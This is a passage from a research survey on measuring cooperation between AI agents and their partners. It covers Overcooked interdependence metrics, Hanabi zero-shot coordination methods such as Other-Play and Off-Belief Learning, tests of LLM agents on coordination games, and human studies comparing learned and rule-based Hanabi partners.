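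A varied set also can't predict the average result with people, even if it includes every type of person. Each partner counts equally, however rare that type is among people, and the selection method favours partners that differ from the rest.

A trial with people is also a limited sample. Wang and colleagues recruited participants through a university, and all were between 18 and 35. A small group may not include anyone with an unusual habit that matters later. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* tested agents with a scripted cook who only put tomatoes in the pot, in a kitchen where onion soup was quicker to make. The agent trained by Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored 278 with this cook, while agents from three other methods scored between 16 and 23.

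Tests with the scripted cooks also showed a difference that tests with a human proxy had not. In the Counter Circuit layout, agents trained by Hidden-Utility Self-Play and MEP scored about the same with the proxy (107 and 110 points). With a scripted cook who kept putting dishes on the counters, they scored 79 and 53. The Hidden-Utility Self-Play agent also did significantly better with people in that layout, although only about a dozen people played it.

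A held-out set of programs is a good way to find faults before a trial with people, because programs take few resources to run and a developer can repeat the test with exactly the same partners after every change to the agent. An agent that fails with a reasonable partner has a real weakness, but one that succeeds with all of them may still fail with a kind of person nobody thought to include. The developer also needs new partners from time to time, because after an agent has been repeatedly adjusted to do well with one set, that set no longer tests how it plays with unfamiliar partners.

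## Measuring whether teammates rely on each other

A good team score doesn't prove that the team cooperated, because in most Overcooked kitchens one capable player can do all the work. If that player is a person making up for a useless program, the program gets credit for the person's work. Testing with more varied partners doesn't solve this problem if the researcher still looks only at the score.

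In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) instead counted how often one player's work depended on the other's. They posted the study in February 2025 and later published it at AAAI, a large AI conference.

### What an action needs and what it changes

The method uses the notation of STRIPS, a planning system from 1971. It describes a situation as a list of true facts, such as "the counter is empty", and gives each action a three lists:

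- pre(a), the facts that must be true before the action
- add(a), the facts that the action makes true
- del(a), the facts that the action makes false

An interdependence is a pair of actions by different players, i and j, in which the earlier action supplies something the later one needs:

add(aⱼ at time t) ⊆ pre(aᵢ at time t + k)

The symbol ⊆ means that every fact in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. Player j is the giver and player i is the receiver.

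Some of these pairs achieve nothing, as when two cooks hand the same onion back and forth. Biswas and colleagues therefore call an interdependence constructive only if it meets two conditions. The object must end up in the goal, which in Overcooked is a delivered soup. It also must not move in a loop, meaning that the giver can't get it back in the same state and the receiver can't have held it in that state before.

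To separate offers from cooperation, the study also records "trigger" actions, which create something the partner could use, such as putting an onion on a shared counter. The researchers then calculate the share of these offers that the agent didn't use. If a person puts ten onions on the counter and the agent uses three, that share is 70 percent.

### One onion, used or ignored

Suppose a person and an agent are cooking in Counter Circuit, where players can pass onions across the middle. The step numbers are invented.

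| Step | Action | What it needs | What it makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Person puts an onion on the counter | Person holds the onion, counter is empty | Onion is on the counter |
| 14 | Agent picks up the onion | Onion is on the counter, agent's hands are empty | Agent holds the onion |
| 18 | Agent puts the onion in the pot | Agent holds the onion | Onion is in the pot |

The software keeps a list of the effects of each player's actions that still hold, and checks whether each new action depends on anything in the other player's list. At step 14, the agent's action depends on a condition the person created. If the team later delivers the soup, this counts as one constructive interdependence.

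Now suppose the agent walks past the onion and fetches another from the dispenser. The person has made an offer, but nothing the agent does depends on it. The count of interdependencies is zero, and the share of offers not taken up is 100 percent. If the pair still finishes the soup, it earns the same 20 points as before.

### High scores with little cooperation

Biswas and colleagues tested agents trained with four methods used in earlier Overcooked studies: COLE, MEP, Hidden-Utility Self-Play and Fictitious Co-Play. The agents played in Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, and in Forced Coordination, where it is required.

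When each agent played with its own copy in Counter Circuit, COLE and Hidden-Utility Self-Play both scored 120 points. These equal scores did not show how much more the COLE teammates relied on each other. They averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies, compared with 1.8 for the Hidden-Utility Self-Play pair.

The researchers next paired the agents with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter for its partner. Over 50 runs, COLE ignored 89 percent of these offers and MEP 76 percent. The other two agents ignored all of them and scored nothing. In this test the reward did reveal the failure, because the scripted cook never finished a soup itself.

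People are more flexible. The researchers recruited 36 students aged 18 to 31. Five took part in a pilot and 31 in the final study. Each person played 16 one-minute rounds with different agents, according to the extended version (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025). The table shows averages per round.

| Training method | Optional: reward | Optional: constructive | Optional: offers not taken up | Required: reward | Required: constructive | Required: offers not taken up |
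|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Counter Circuit, where each soup is worth 20 points, the COLE teams delivered nearly four soups a round. Those soups contained more than 11 onions, yet the players relied on each other less than twice a round. The best team with an MEP agent scored 80 points with only 1.3 constructive interdependencies.

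Reward correlated with constructive interdependence at 0.19 in Counter Circuit and 0.81 in Forced Coordination. A high score was therefore a poor guide to cooperation in Counter Circuit, where players could manage without cooperating. But a high score didn't imply bad cooperation, since COLE had both the highest average reward and the most interdependence there.

Participants rated their partners' responsiveness in Counter Circuit at 3.33 out of 5, slightly above neutral, although the agents had ignored most of their offers.

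The count of interdependencies doesn't distinguish an agent that helps from one that accepts help. Fictitious Co-Play agents ignored 98 percent of people's offers in Counter Circuit, but their teams still averaged one constructive interdependence a round. In most of these, the person probably used something the agent had put down.

The software may also record an offer where none was intended, such as when a person puts an onion on the counter just to free their hands. Forced Coordination is a useful comparison because players there have to pass items to each other, yet the agents still left about 40 percent of offers unused. The difference between that figure and the 70 to 98 percent in Counter Circuit is better evidence than the higher figures alone.

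The study has no margins of error for these averages and no pairs of people for comparison. Two students playing together might also have passed few onions in Counter Circuit, so the results don't show that the agents cooperate less than people do.

### When working separately is the better plan

An efficient team may have good reasons not to interact. If two cooks each fill their own pot and stay out of each other's way, they have divided the work well, but their measured interdependence is zero. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that researchers recognise this as "pooled" interdependence, in which people contribute separately to a shared result, but their measure does not include it.

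The objection is weaker in Counter Circuit, where passing onions is quicker than carrying them. A low count there suggests a missed opportunity, though passing is riskier because the onion is wasted if the partner ignores it. In Asymmetric Advantages, where each player has a separate room with everything needed to make soup, a low count could reflect good teamwork. The measure also misses cooperation that doesn't involve an object, such as stepping aside in a corridor.

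*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) treats dividing the work as a form of coordination. In one of its tasks, a team of programs chooses among jobs spread over a map, and two programs waste effort if they choose the same job. The researchers found 121 comparisons in which two training methods earned average rewards within 1 percent of each other. In 31 of these, one method produced at least twice as many such clashes as the other. A team can therefore score well while coordinating poorly, even when teammates don't need to hand anything to each other.

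But few clashes can also mean that little is happening. In a simulated warehouse, one method almost never caused blocked movements but made only 0.12 deliveries per game. Another had 14 times the rate of blocked movements and made 2.7 deliveries. Cardei and colleagues therefore recommend choosing several measures to suit the task and reading them alongside the reward, rather than relying on a single "coordination score".

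Another approach is to compare the team with its members working alone. *Measuring the collaboration, not the agent* (2026) requires that

L(team) < min(L(human), L(AI))

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the task went. If one able cook does all the work, the team does no better than that cook would alone and fails the test. Two cooks who divide the work well can pass without ever interacting. The test therefore gives fair credit for working separately, but a team can pass it even if the agent ignores every offer.

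### Kitchens and mazes that force cooperation

A low interdependence count can mean that the team failed to cooperate or that it had no need to, as Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) point out in *Certifying cooperation*. One solution is to use tasks that nobody can complete alone. Zhang and Kambhampati (2014), in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, worked out conditions under which a task requires more than one agent and showed that checking for this requirement is intractable in general.

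In Forced Coordination, the map clearly shows that players need each other's help. Three onions and a dish must cross the counter for every soup, so each 20-point soup involves four interdependencies. The results with people match this ratio almost exactly. COLE teams averaged 56.9 points, or 2.84 soups, which should involve 11.4 interdependencies, the number in the table. Scores and interdependency counts therefore measure nearly the same events in this layout, which largely explains their strong correlation.

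This makes the score in Forced Coordination a good measure of whether the players cooperated, but it can't show whether an agent would notice an offer of help when it could also work alone. Hidden-Utility Self-Play had the highest average reward with people in Forced Coordination, yet its agents ignored 81 percent of people's offers in Counter Circuit.

Molinghen and colleagues automatically tested whether grid mazes with coloured lasers required cooperation. A laser kills any agent of a different colour, but an agent of the same colour can block the beam so that a teammate can pass. For each maze, software searched for a way to get every agent out within a time limit without any agent blocking a beam for a teammate. They certified a maze as requiring cooperation if it could be solved within the limit, but only with such blocking. Only about 8 percent of their random 9 × 9 mazes required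 cooperation.

They then trained pairs of agents with five learning algorithms on 500 smaller mazes and tested them on 500 new ones. When help was optional, both agents escaped in 70 percent of games. Across all the training conditions for these mazes, the agents helped each other in only 161 of 178,353 successful games. When help was required, both escaped in 0.1 percent of games.

Some of these teams still looked moderately successful because agents earned a point for each agent that escaped. With one algorithm, 44 percent of agents got out of the mazes that required help, but usually one agent left and the other stayed behind. Both escaped in only 0.2 percent of games. A score can therefore fail to measure cooperation even when the task requires it, especially if the score rewards partial success. The agents trained for only a million steps, so the experiment doesn't show that these algorithms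 could never learn to help.

### Should agents earn rewards for relying on each other?

Biswas and colleagues also tried using their measure in training. They changed the reward to

r_modified = r_task + α × r_teaming

where r_teaming comes from constructive interdependencies and α was 0.3. Over five million training steps, agents from three of the methods learned to interact more, while their task reward stayed about the same.

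The result shows that agents can learn to rely on each other more without losing points. But the extra interaction didn't earn them more points, and the researchers didn't test these agents with people. An agent might learn to pass onions it could more easily carry itself. The rule against loops wouldn't prevent this, because a slow, unnecessary pass still counts as constructive if the onion ends up in a soup.

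### What the measure needs

To use the method on a new task, researchers must define the goal, list the relevant facts, write code that recognises those facts in the game's records, and specify what each action requires and changes. This is fairly easy in Overcooked, where players handle a few kinds of object in a few ways.

In the extended version, Biswas and colleagues sketch how the method would work for a search-and-rescue team, but they report no results. A firefighter who hands a medical kit to a nurse creates an interdependence when the nurse uses it. Suppose the nurse then gives the kit to a teammate to free a hand, and takes it back to finish the treatment. This exchange is useful, but the rule against loops would exclude it. The researchers suggest marking the kit as "passed temporarily", so somebody has to anticipate such cases and decide which are useful.

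Reliance is harder to measure between language models because their work may consist mostly of text. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave two models separate equipment and gave only one of them the recipe, so they had to talk. It scored requests for help separately from responses, counting each as correct if it moved the task forward. This required the researchers to write out the correct sequences of actions for all 30 tasks by hand, which would be impractical for open-ended work. *HAS-Bench* (2026) instead rates whether an agent used a person's feedback in its later planning, editing or other actions. This extends the measurement of offers and take-up to tasks without a symbolic description, but it relies on a judgement about whether the agent used the advice.

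Researchers can also test reliance by making some of one team's actions random and recording how much the other team's results fall, as *Beyond Task Performance* (2026) describes. A steep fall shows strong dependence, and researchers don't have to describe each action's effects to measure it. But a steep fall also shows that the partnership is fragile, so a larger fall isn't always better.

Hidden information is hard to capture in a list of physical facts. In the lamp game, the receiver needs to know which box holds the prize but can open either box without knowing, so a description of the physical actions would miss the players' reliance on the lamp. The search-and-rescue example avoids a similar problem by treating "the victim's location is known" as a fact that the nurse needs. This works if everyone understands the message the same way, but if the players use opposite codes, the description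 must also include what each player thinks the signal means.

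## Hanabi with independently trained AI partners

Hanabi is a much harder test than Overcooked of whether separately trained programs share conventions. Hanabi players can't see their own cards, so a team that shares no information has to guess, and three wrong guesses end the game. In Overcooked, many teams can finish a soup without communicating.

### Why the Hanabi Challenge set two tasks

Regular Hanabi groups agree on conventions, sometimes using long written guides, but people also do fairly well with strangers. Even in their first game, beginners point out playable cards, and they play cards they only partly know because they assume the hint had a purpose.

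Bard and colleagues defined two Hanabi tasks. In the self-play task, one learning process controls every player and searches for the best policy for the whole team. In the ad hoc task, the agent plays with unfamiliar teammates. The tasks need separate scores because the value of a policy in Hanabi depends on the teammates' policies.

Learning to cooperate is hard even in self-play, because a team can get stuck in an equilibrium where players don't send signals because their partners wouldn't act on them, and don't look for signals because their partners don't send any. A program that solves this problem has still only learned to play with copies of itself.

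The protocol for the ad hoc task has four steps:

- Collect a pool of varied agents that the tested agent has never met. They can be handwritten or trained by self-play.
- Pick one member of the pool and show the tested agent ten games in which that member plays with its own copies.
- Put the tested agent in a random seat for a single game. Copies of the chosen member fill all the other seats, so a clash between two members of the pool can't spoil the result.
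- Erase what the agent learned and start again. Each member of the pool needs at least 1,000 such trials, using at least 100 different sets of ten games.

Researchers should also report how well each member of the pool plays with copies of itself and with the other members, to show how varied the pool is.

The ten games give the agent examples of a working convention, which it would not get in zero-shot coordination. These examples are much like the recorded moves that helped Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic agents. The agent then has to work out what the signals mean.

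### Good scores alone, almost nothing together

Bard and colleagues left the ten games out of their experiment because neither of their learning programs could use them. They took the ten best agents from separate training runs of one program, ACHA, and added the best agent from another, Rainbow. In two-player games, every one of these agents averaged at least 20 points with its own copy. When the researchers paired different agents for 1,000 games each, scores dropped sharply, and some agents scored essentially zero with every partner. Scores were no better in four-player teams.

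The agents had learned different codes. One ACHA agent gave a colour hint to mean its partner could discard the fourth card. Another chose the hint's colour to tell its partner which card to play. A partner that misreads such hints plays the wrong cards, and the team soon loses all its lives and scores 0. The older scoring would have made the same misunderstandings look less disastrous.

Rainbow agents from separate training runs learned nearly the same strategy every time, usually hinting a card's rank to tell the partner to play the newest card. Bard and colleagues suspect that this was partly because Rainbow remembered only the last action, which left it few conventions to choose from. Its best two-player agent also scored only 20.64 points in self-play, compared with 22.73 for ACHA.

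### A near-perfect team that no stranger could join

The handwritten program WTFWThat is the clearest example of an agent that scores high in self-play but would be useless as a stranger's partner. With five players, it averages 24.89 points out of 25 and gets a perfect score in 91.5 percent of games.

It relies on a trick from mathematical puzzles about coloured hats, which is easier to follow in a related program called HatBot. In a five-player game, each player holds four cards. HatBot can recommend playing or discarding any one of them, which makes eight recommendations, numbered here from 0 to 7. There are also eight kinds of hint, because a player can tell any of four teammates about either a colour or a rank.

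Suppose Ann sees her teammates' hands and works out recommendation 3 for Bob, 6 for Cat, 1 for Dan and 4 for Eve. She adds them up and takes the remainder after dividing by 8:

3 + 6 + 1 + 4 = 14, and 14 mod 8 = 6

Ann then gives the kind of hint that stands for 6. Bob can see Cat's, Dan's and Eve's hands, so he knows that their recommendations add up to 11. His own must be 3, because 11 + 3 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8. Cat, Dan and Eve do the same calculation for their own hands, so all four players learn what to do from one hint.

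WTFWThat uses a code similar to HatBot's to send facts about the cards instead of recommendations. Bard and colleagues say that people could learn HatBot's code, but that WTFWThat's requires too much bookkeeping to be practical for them. Someone who knew neither code would learn from a hint only that, say, their second card is a 3, and might play it.

The trick is less useful in a small team. With two players, each hint has only one receiver, and WTFWThat averages 19.45. With four players, it scores 24.83, and FireFlower, a program written around human-style conventions, scores 21.78. A developer choosing by four-player self-play score would pick WTFWThat, although FireFlower's conventions are much closer to what a person might expect.

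Bard and colleagues did not test WTFWThat with strangers, so this conclusion is inferred from its code. They did pair ACHA agents with another handwritten program, SmartBot. SmartBot crashed because it was written on the assumption that nobody would make some of the moves the ACHA agents made. After simple repairs, the pairs scored zero.

### Other-Play: shuffle the labels

A small game from later research shows how training can discourage private codes. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, who is behind a wall, tries to name it. Alice can leave a lamp off or switch it on without losing points. She can also remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, which loses the pair 5 points, or end the game, which earns them 1 point. If Bob guesses, the pair gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 10 for a wrong one. If he declines to guess, they gain half a point.

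In the earlier lamp game, self-play settles on either "on means cat" or the opposite code, so an Alice and a Bob from different training runs score 10 if their codes match and −10 if they don't.

Other-Play, the method Hu and colleagues introduced with the lever game, trains an agent with a copy of itself whose interchangeable labels have been shuffled. Here the labels are "on" and "off":

| What the pair does | Score with an exact copy | Average score with a shuffled copy |
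|---|---|---|
| Uses a lamp code | 10 | (10 − 10) / 2 = 0 |
| Removes the wall | 10 − 5 = 5 | 5 |
| Leaves the game | 1 | 1 |

Self-play chooses by the middle column and learns a code. Other-Play chooses by the last column and removes the wall. In general, it looks for the policy π with the highest value of

J_OP(π) = average over φ of J(π, φ(π))

where φ is one way of relabelling the game without changing its rules, and φ(π) is the same policy with the labels changed.

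The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable and can be relabelled in 120 ways (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022). Before each training game, Other-Play draws a random relabelling for each player, so one player's red may be the other's blue for the whole game. A rule such as "red means discard your first card" then fails most of the time, and the agents therefore stop using it. A colour hint still shows the partner which stack a card belongs to, because the cards and stacks change labels together.

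Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, a self-play method that was then among the strongest at Hanabi. They also tried an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable. Each row below covers twelve agents, from three training runs of each of four network designs.

| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
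| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are nearly identical, while the cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. Other-Play raised cross-play scores substantially, but card prediction alone raised them slightly more, perhaps because it trained agents to rely on what they knew about their cards.

Shuffling the colours can't remove every private code. One agent trained with Other-Play used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are labelled. Ranks can't be shuffled, because a 1 has to be played before a 2. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that Other-Play agents tend to hint a card's rank to mean "play this", and that the partner often plays the card without knowing its colour. Other-Play also requires someone to list the interchangeable labels in advance,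 which is easy for Hanabi's colours but difficult in most real tasks.

### A small test with people

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent, which had also trained with card prediction, and one with a leading self-play agent. Nobody told them anything about either agent. The order of the agents varied, and two people played each deck, one with each agent.

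People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent (standard errors of about 1.2). The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three (p = 0.004).

These averages count the cards on the stacks even when the team lost all its lives, which happened in 45 percent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 percent with the other agent. Under the published rules those games would score 0, so the averages could not have exceeded 13.75 and 3.75 even if every other game had been perfect. The Other-Play agent was clearly the better partner, but still a poor one in nearly half its games.

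### Off-Belief Learning: read the past as if it were simpler

A private code works only if the sender gives a move a special meaning and the receiver knows that meaning. Other-Play makes the code unreliable for both. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) instead controls what the receiver may infer.

The method starts with a policy π₀ that moves at random. The new agent, π₁, learns to act as if everyone had followed π₀ until now and will follow π₁ from now on. If h is what a player has seen so far, the value of being in that position is

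V(h) = Σ P(w | h, π₀) × V₁(w)

The sum runs over every full game state w that fits what the player has seen. P is the probability of that state if all past moves had come from π₀, and V₁ is the expected score if everyone plays π₁ from there.

In the cat-and-dog game, a random Alice would switch on the lamp equally often for either animal, so Bob learns nothing from it. A guess is worth 0 on average, so he takes the half point. Alice can then expect 0.5 from using the lamp, 1 from leaving and 5 from removing the wall, so she removes it.

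The split between past and future matters because if Alice simply learned the best response to a random partner, she would leave for 1 point. A random Bob would often guess wrong even with the animal in front of him.

For Hanabi, training has three stages:

- A network learns to predict a player's hidden cards from the record of the game, using games between random players.
- The agent trains on imagined continuations. On each turn the software draws a likely hand from that network, tries the agent's move with that hand, and has the partner reply using the current π₁.
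- The finished agent becomes the new π₀, and the process repeats.

At level 1, a hint that a card is red means only that the card is red. At level 2, the agent assumes the same hint comes from a level 1 player, who tends to share useful facts, so the card is more likely to be worth playing. Conventions return one level at a time, and every training run should produce the same ones. Hu and colleagues prove that a given starting policy π₀ leads to exactly one trained policy π₁ when players take turns and the training is exact.

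The table also includes scores with two unfamiliar partners. Rank Bot uses rank hints to signal "play this card", and Color Bot uses colour hints.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Off-Belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
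| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |

At level 1, players can score nearly 21 points without any conventions. Higher levels nearly match Other-Play in self-play and beat it in cross-play.

The last two columns are less reassuring. Other-Play does badly with Color Bot. It does well with Rank Bot because Rank Bot is itself an Other-Play agent. From level 2 to level 4, the Off-Belief agents improve in cross-play but get slightly worse with Rank Bot, so their gains with each other do not extend to every partner.

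### Ordinary self-play with more randomness

Neither method turned out to be necessary for a high cross-play score. Many self-play programs earn a small bonus during training for keeping their choices random. The bonus is α times the entropy of the policy:

−Σ π(a) log π(a)

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain to choose one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary self-play agents with different values of α. In the tests, each agent took its most probable action.

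| Players | Low α: self-play | Low α: cross-play | High α: self-play | High α: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The low setting was 0.01, and the high setting was 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. In four-player games, teams scored either almost nothing or 24 with independently trained partners, depending on this setting, while their self-play scores differed by a quarter of a point.

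Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealised form of training, a large enough α always leads to the same policy, which treats interchangeable labels alike. But that policy may be bad. In a version of the cat-and-dog game where removing the wall deducts 8 points, removing it still earns 2 points, compared with 1 for leaving. Agents trained with high α leave anyway, because their training partners often act at random, which makes removing the wall too risky.

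The failures of 2019 therefore came partly from how researchers trained their agents. These failures are still good evidence about the self-play score, because it did not predict them.

### Partners trained by other methods

A cross-play score of 24 means an agent works well with others trained in the same way. Lucas and Allen (2022) object in *Any-Play* that this test is narrow, because nobody outside the laboratory can expect a partner to be trained with the same algorithm. In an earlier experiment, people disliked playing with an agent that did very well in this kind of cross-play. Lucas and Allen therefore tested agents in inter-algorithm cross-play, with partners trained by other methods.

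They also proposed a training method, Any-Play. One player, the specialiser, receives a secret number before each game and develops a different style of play for each number. The other, the accommodator, tries to guess the number from the specialiser's moves. Both earn the reward

r = r_game + λ log q(z | o)

where z is the secret number, q is the probability the accommodator gives to it after observing o, and λ sets the weight of the guessing task. The specialiser has to find several recognisable ways to play well, and the accommodator has to cope with all of them. Only the accommodator takes part in the tests.

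Lucas and Allen paired 128 two-player agents from nine methods and ran 2,500 games for each pairing. The last column below covers only partners from three methods that were not designed for play with strangers.

| Training | Self-play | Same method | Other methods | Partners not built for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
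| SAD with card prediction | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD with card prediction and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Off-Belief Learning ranked first when its agents played with independently trained agents of the same method, but last when they played with agents trained by other methods. Adding Other-Play raised the same-method score by more than 4 points but did not change the score with other methods. Across all nine methods, the correlation between same-method and other-method cross-play scores was only 0.24.

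Any-Play's lead is modest, and a different pool of agents could produce a different ranking. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen borrowed from earlier work, 74 were built on SAD, as their own were. They argue that this probably gave Any-Play no advantage, because SAD agents do badly in this pool despite being so common. But Off-Belief agents had few partners of a similar kind.

Pairing agents across training methods is not necessarily closer to testing them with people, either. When paired with a program that imitates human players, the Off-Belief agents of 2021 scored about twice as much as Other-Play agents, but Other-Play agents ranked higher in this pool. Lucas and Allen leave open whether their score predicts which partners people prefer.

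### Language models from different companies

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), pairs of different language models played the cat-and-dog game and scored well below the 5 points they could have had by removing the wall. The models had been told that they would play with independently developed partners. One might have expected them to share human conventions, since they can play from a written description of the game without any training for it.

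In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that the code was arbitrary, then decided that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, which received the signal, decided that "on" naturally meant the dog.

Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy made its play worse. It removed the wall only about 5 percent of the time, down from about 75 percent. It now always switched on the lamp, whichever animal it saw, so the lamp carried no information.

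More capable models did not reliably do better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually found the safe solution that larger ones missed. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

The same kind of mistake occurred in a small version of Hanabi. The player receiving a hint often assumed that every hinted card should be played, when the player giving the hint had not meant that.

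Hayler and colleagues then added a short instruction to avoid any signal that an equivalent one could replace, which is roughly Other-Play in words. With this instruction, the models consistently removed the wall. But in games where the players had time to establish a code together, it made the models keep choosing the safe option instead. Such an agent might never adopt a useful signal that a person tried to teach it.

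### Do different random seeds suffice?

Even if developers agree on a method, each team will write its own code. Most cross-play tests use one team's code and change only the random seed, so they could miss failures caused by differences between teams' code. Wolski and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with Other-Play in the card game Yokai.

Researchers have begun to use Yōkai because Hanabi cross-play scores are now close to the maximum. In the game, as described in *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026), players sort face-down cards into groups by colour without talking. On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards, moves one, and then turns over a hint card or places one on the table. A hint card can show several colours and doesn't have to be truthful. Players can end the game early, and if the cards are correctly grouped, each hint card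 still face down is worth 5 points. If the groups are wrong, they lose that reward, so they have to judge what their partner knows.

Other-Play, Off-Belief Learning and high-entropy self-play all have nearly perfect cross-play scores in Hanabi. In Yokai, Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that all three scored lower in cross-play than in self-play, and that the methods ranked differently than in Hanabi. A high cross-play score in one game is therefore weak evidence that even the same method will work well with unfamiliar partners in another game.

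Wolski and colleagues made 22 implementations of Other-Play, varying the network type, the randomness bonus, the starting weights, the learning-rate schedule and other details that programmers often choose differently. They trained eight agents with each implementation, 176 in all. They discarded the eleven implementations whose self-play scores fell below 5 and compared the other eleven.

| Partners | Mean score | 95 percent interval |
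|---|---|---|
| Same implementation, different seed | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The difference of 0.04 points is well within the margin of error. For Other-Play in Yokai, changing only the seed was a good substitute for changing both the seed and the code. If two companies both used this method, they could estimate how well their agents would work together by testing with different seeds.

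The study covers one game, one basic learning algorithm and one coordination method. A single team also chose all the variations, and independent teams might interpret a method's description in ways that team did not consider.

The result does not directly show how well an agent will play with people, because people are not trained with Other-Play. In the 2020 test, the self-play agent lost all its lives in 17 of 20 games with board game players, although it had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed.

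Hu and colleagues consider a high cross-play score necessary but not sufficient for playing well with people. The Overcooked results of Kang and colleagues cast doubt on whether it is necessary, since their E3T agents did worse than ordinary self-play agents in cross-play but better with people.

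## Hanabi with human players

Few researchers have tested Hanabi agents with people, because such trials take a lot of time. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, listed earlier results for two-player games, including four agents that had played with people:

| Agent | How it was made | Self-play score | Score with people |
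|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional AI | Written by hand | 12.6 | 15.0 |
| Implicature AI | Written by hand | 18.9 | about 15 |
| SAD with card prediction | Self-play | 24.0 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | Self-play with shuffled colours | 24.1 | 15.8 |

Intentional AI, which follows rules based on how people make themselves understood in ordinary conversation, scored higher with people than with a copy of itself. The last two rows come from Hu and colleagues' test with board game players. The other tests used different players and conditions, so small differences between rows mean little. Pairs of people on the website Hanab.live average 17 points, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), so none of the four agents matched a typical human partner there.

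A score doesn't show whether the person would want to play with the agent again. Two studies of this question from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, give different impressions of learned partners.

### A rule-based and a learned partner in 2021

In the first study, 29 adults played with SmartBot, a handwritten program with the highest self-play score of any rule-based agent at the time, and with an Other-Play agent of the kind in the table. Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it, because Other-Play prepares agents for unfamiliar partners.

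After a practice game, each person played three games with one agent and three with the other. The researchers varied the order and didn't say which agent was which. After each game, participants rated 12 statements from 1 to 7, such as "I understand the agent's intentions". At the end they compared the two agents directly.

Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.709), but the study could easily have missed a difference of a point or two. There were at most 87 games with each agent, every game used a different random deck, and people improved during the session.

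The preference was much clearer. On average, people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, found it more reliable and felt it understood them better. They also judged it the better Hanabi player, although the scores did not support this. MIT Lincoln Laboratory wrote in an article about the study that all 29 participants preferred SmartBot, but the paper reports only a significant average preference.

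Mental workload was the only comparison without a clear result. Some participants found the Other-Play agent undemanding because they had given up on it, so a low workload can be a bad sign in a partnership. After the agent failed to act on several hints, one player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

The 19 participants who considered themselves experts rated the Other-Play agent much lower than the ten novices did on teamwork, comfort and understanding, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts choose moves by recognising familiar situations, which is harder with a partner whose moves make no sense to them. The difference matters outside games because the first users of a specialised assistant are likely to be experts.

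### High scores with the less popular partner

Some people preferred SmartBot even though they had scored far more with the Other-Play agent. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent, one of them twice, and all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. The table shows totals over three games, out of a maximum of 75, for these three and for the participant with the highest combined total.

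| Participant | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot | Preference for SmartBot, where 4 is neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | 54 | 6 |
| 6 | 57 | 28 | 7 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | 7 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | 7 |

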